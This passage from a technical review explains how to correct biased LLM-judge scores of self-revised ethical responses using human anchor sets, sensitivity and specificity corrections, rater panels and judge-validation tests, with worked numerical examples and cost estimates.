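Adjusting for length can also remove a real improvement. For example, a revision may be longer because it tells someone who has taken an overdose to call an ambulance. Researchers should therefore report the gain both with and without the adjustment. Neither figure corrects for a judge's preference for certain content, such as moral disclaimers.

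### Correcting scores with an anchor set

An *anchor set* is a random sample of the evaluated responses that people also rate. It can correct an error that every model judge makes, because people's ratings set the standard. For scores on a scale, the correction is:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all responses + mean of (human rating − judge's score) in the anchor set

This is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. If the judge scores N responses and people rate a much smaller number n, the variance of the corrected mean is roughly:

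variance = (variance of the judge's scores / N) + (variance of the human-minus-judge differences / n)

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 revisions an average score of 7.4. In an anchor set of 200, human ratings average 0.7 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected mean is 6.7. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for the judge's scores and 1.2 for the differences between human and judge ratings, the variance of the corrected mean is 2.25/2,000 + 1.44/200 = 0.0083, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.18 points. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 308 human ratings instead of 200.

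The judge therefore saves about a third of the human work in this example. A judge that always scores responses exactly 2 points too high would save far more, because the correction removes a constant error completely. Precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary between responses.

To measure a gain, people should rate the draft and the revision for the same prompts:

corrected gain = judge's mean gain + mean of (human gain − judge's gain) in the anchor set

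The second term estimates the differential judge error with its sign reversed. Using the same prompts for both groups also removes the noise that would arise if one group happened to have harder requests.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge a weight, λ:

corrected mean = human mean in the anchor set + λ × (judge's mean on all responses − judge's mean in the anchor set)

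With λ = 1, this is the same as the first formula. The best value of λ falls towards zero as the judge approaches chance, which leaves only the human average, so a poor judge does little to improve or worsen the estimate.

The sample has to be random. Crayton's automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 on a balanced sample but 0.669 on one rich in difficult cases. Difficult cases are useful for finding faults, but oversampling them gives a misleading estimate of how often the faults occur. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking*, most work on these corrections also assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to the ratings they have already seen. A team that adds human ratings wherever early results look surprising needs a different method.

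An evaluation still needs an anchor set even if its judge has been trained on human ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human ratings of medical answers. The models then used a wider range of scores, much as people did, but their average correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

For verdicts such as "harmful" or "harmless", researchers can correct the total using two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If p is the true share of harmful responses, the judge flags:

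observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

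Suppose a judge flags 40% of drafts and 10% of revisions, an apparent improvement of 30 percentage points. Human labels reveal different error rates for the two groups:

| | Drafts | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Calculation | 0.30 / 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.58 |
| True share harmful | 37.5% | 13.8% |

The real improvement is 23.7 points. Out of 1,000 revisions, about 138 are harmful. The judge flags 83 of these and misses 55, and it also flags 17 harmless revisions.

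Circularity could cause this kind of fall in sensitivity. The critic removes the harms it can detect, so most of the harmful revisions that remain contain harms it missed. A judge with the same blind spots will miss many of them too.

Applying the drafts' error rates to the revisions would give (0.10 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0. The revisions would appear completely harmless, and the estimated improvement would be 37.5 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 30, so each group needs its own error rates.

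*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a worse failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of a Mistral judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

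The study recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, for each group. In the worked example, J is 0.80 for drafts and 0.58 for revisions. A large difference is a reason not to apply the same error rates to both groups, but doing so can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models, yet correcting both with shared error rates produced a clear gap between them, although their accuracy was almost equal.

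Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one set of items also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs and applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs of comments by two human reviewers, a type missing from the 164. The study calls this assumption plausible but untested. Such an assumption is more doubtful when error rates measured on drafts are applied to revisions, because the critic has changed the revisions to remove whatever it detected.

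The correction also has a margin of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance, which in the present notation is:

variance = [r(1 − r)/N + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here r is the observed rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the labelled sample. If the judge scores 2,000 drafts and 2,000 revisions, and people label a random 200 of each, the gain of 23.7 points has a margin of error of about 8 points. The human labels alone would give an equally precise estimate, mainly because 200 random revisions contain only about 28 harmful ones, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity well.

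Adding the mean human-minus-judge difference gives the same corrected rates on average and reduces the margin to about 6 points. This method is better when the anchor set is a random sample of the evaluated responses. The sensitivity and specificity formula is useful when the share of harmful responses in the labelled sample differs from that in the evaluated responses. Lee and colleagues show that it can remain unbiased in that case if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

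### Choosing the raters

Researchers should choose raters based on what the score is meant to measure. People responsible for the constitution can rate adherence, and users can rate helpfulness. A panel rating harm should include people with relevant expertise and people from groups the response could affect. The instructions given to raters can change which response wins, so researchers should publish them with the results.

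With a fixed budget, rating more responses usually makes an average more precise than adding raters for each response does. Suppose the difference between human and judge scores (human minus judge) has a standard deviation of 1 point across responses, and individual raters add noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. Six hundred ratings spread over 600 responses give a standard error of √((1 + 1.44)/600) = 0.064. Three ratings on each of 200 responses give √(1/200 + 1.44/600) = 0.086. But researchers need at least two ratings on some responses to measure disagreement between raters.

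Yes-or-no labels need more raters, because a rater's mistake counts as an error by the judge. Suppose 13.8% of revisions are harmful and each rater mislabels 5% of the harmful revisions and 5% of the harmless ones. About a quarter of the revisions that a single rater labels harmful would actually be harmless, so a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of about 75%. A majority vote of three raters reduces this problem if their mistakes are independent.

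Vaugrante and Hagendorff used larger panels, with 10 people rating how positive each sentence was and 15 rating its toxicity. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for several raters, was 0.86 for positivity and 0.68 for toxicity. The model judges also matched people less closely on toxicity. A report on ethical responses should give an agreement figure for each question, since agreement about helpfulness is weak evidence of agreement about harm.

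Discarding the responses on which people disagree can make a judge look better than it is. In *Who Judges Matters*, three researchers labelled 400 pairs, and the study excluded one researcher under criteria set in advance. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs (κ = 0.48), which the study used as the human standard. The other 134 probably included many of the hardest cases. Averaging the raters' labels would keep these pairs in the analysis.

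Comparisons between judges and people also need to measure both against the same standard. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, judges matched one person's ratings of task quality less closely than another person did. Against the mean of three people's ratings, their average correlation rose to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. This doesn't show that the judges were better than a person, because the mean of three ratings is less noisy and therefore easier to match. A fair test leaves one person out and compares both that person and the judge with the mean of the others.

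The parts of a response that a program can check don't need human raters. For example, a program could replace a correct emergency number with a wrong one in half of the responses and record how often the judge detects the error. This would measure the judge's sensitivity to one kind of error.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research that found fewer than 8% of studies using a model judge explicitly validated it against people. Studies that do validate the judge often report a correlation or an agreement rate without saying what figure would be good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 responses.

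The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each response, it compares how well the judge and the omitted rater agree with the remaining raters. The judge's advantage is the share of responses on which it does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the rater's advantage is the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if:

judge's advantage > rater's advantage − ε

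The difference must be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The most relevant dataset contains ratings of the emotional support that chatbots offered to queer young people. GPT-4o passed overall, beating three of the four experts. When Calderon and colleagues tested ten aspects of the replies separately, all the models did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four others. The aspects they struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

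Many evaluations can't use this test because different people rate different responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to that situation. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each response, replaces one with the judge's label and calculates the change in agreement. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%, after allowing for chance.

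Eighteen recent models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%), and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Results differed between two datasets close to ethical evaluation. On Scruples, a collection of moral judgements, human agreement was 0.38, and substituting Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45. On DICES-350, a collection of safety ratings, human agreement was 0.20, and substituting a model lowered it for ten of the eleven models.

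Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. They also found in simulations that a judge can pass by following the larger of two groups of raters while ignoring the smaller one. If the groups might see harm differently, researchers can run the test separately in each.

Passing either test does not validate a measured gain. A judge that passes on drafts and revisions separately could still flag drafts at a rate 4 percentage points too high and revisions at a rate 4 points too low, which would create a false improvement of 8 points. Evaluators can use the tests to help choose a judge, but they still need the anchor set to correct the result.

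### Correcting judges by consensus

Some methods try to remove bias without human labels by treating the average of several judges as the standard. In *UDA*, ten models judged one another's answers, which gave each model a rating from each judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust these ratings. Its inputs included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which could indicate self-preference. Training rewarded adjustments that brought each judge's ratings closer to all the judges' average.

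On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The most that any judge overrated its own answers, relative to the other judges, fell from 56% to 4%. These improvements are useful for ranking different models, where the judges' biases often point in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a bias that most judges share. They also prove, for a simplified version, that moving judges towards their average never increases the total size of their errors, though it may not reduce it either. If three judges misjudge revisions by +0.9, −0.6 and 0 points, the average error is +0.1, and moving all three to the average cuts the total from 1.5 points to 0.3. If their errors are +0.9, +0.6 and +0.3, all three end up at +0.6. They then agree perfectly, but the most accurate judge has become less accurate and the total is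 still 1.8 points.

An evaluation's reference labels can also come from consensus among the judges it tests. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report an average accuracy of 96.5% for judges marking answers to difficult questions. However, for 553 of the 600 answers, the label was the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge designs being tested. On 429 of these, all the designs agreed, so every design was correct by definition. The judges had the verified answer to each question, so shared mistakes were probably uncommon. Ethical responses usually have no verified answer, and the same procedure would count the judges' shared preference as the truth.

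### What the design costs

Model judgements are cheap compared with the rest of the evaluation. If three judges score four versions of the answer to each of 500 prompts, they produce 6,000 scores. Pairwise comparisons need more judgements, and *Who Judges Matters* used 9,312 verdicts for 194 prompts.

An anchor set of 200 prompts, with three people rating both the draft and the revision, needs 1,200 ratings. At three minutes each, that is 60 hours of work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid an average of £9.95 an hour, and at that rate the ratings would cost about £600. Clinicians or lawyers at £100 an hour would cost £6,000.

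Small anchor sets can leave a result too imprecise to be of much use. With 48 labelled responses per condition, Crayton estimated one corrected difference at 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points, but the corrected rate in that example is exactly zero, so the interval can extend only upward. If the judge had passed 50% of the responses instead of 30%, the same formula would require nearly 900 labels.

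Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labelled responses they need by starting with 10 of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. This is hard to do with revised ethical responses because researchers don't know which ones are harmful until people have rated them.

Crayton suggests that researchers first pay for enough ratings of matched responses to establish whether the difference is positive, then pay for more labels only if they need a correction and can justify applying it. For self-revision, a team with little money should therefore begin with human ratings of drafts and revisions for the same prompts. Those ratings measure the gain even if the model judge is useless, and adding more model judges cannot replace them. The team will also need new ratings after changing the critique prompt, the judge or the kinds of request, because any of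 these changes can alter the judge's errors.
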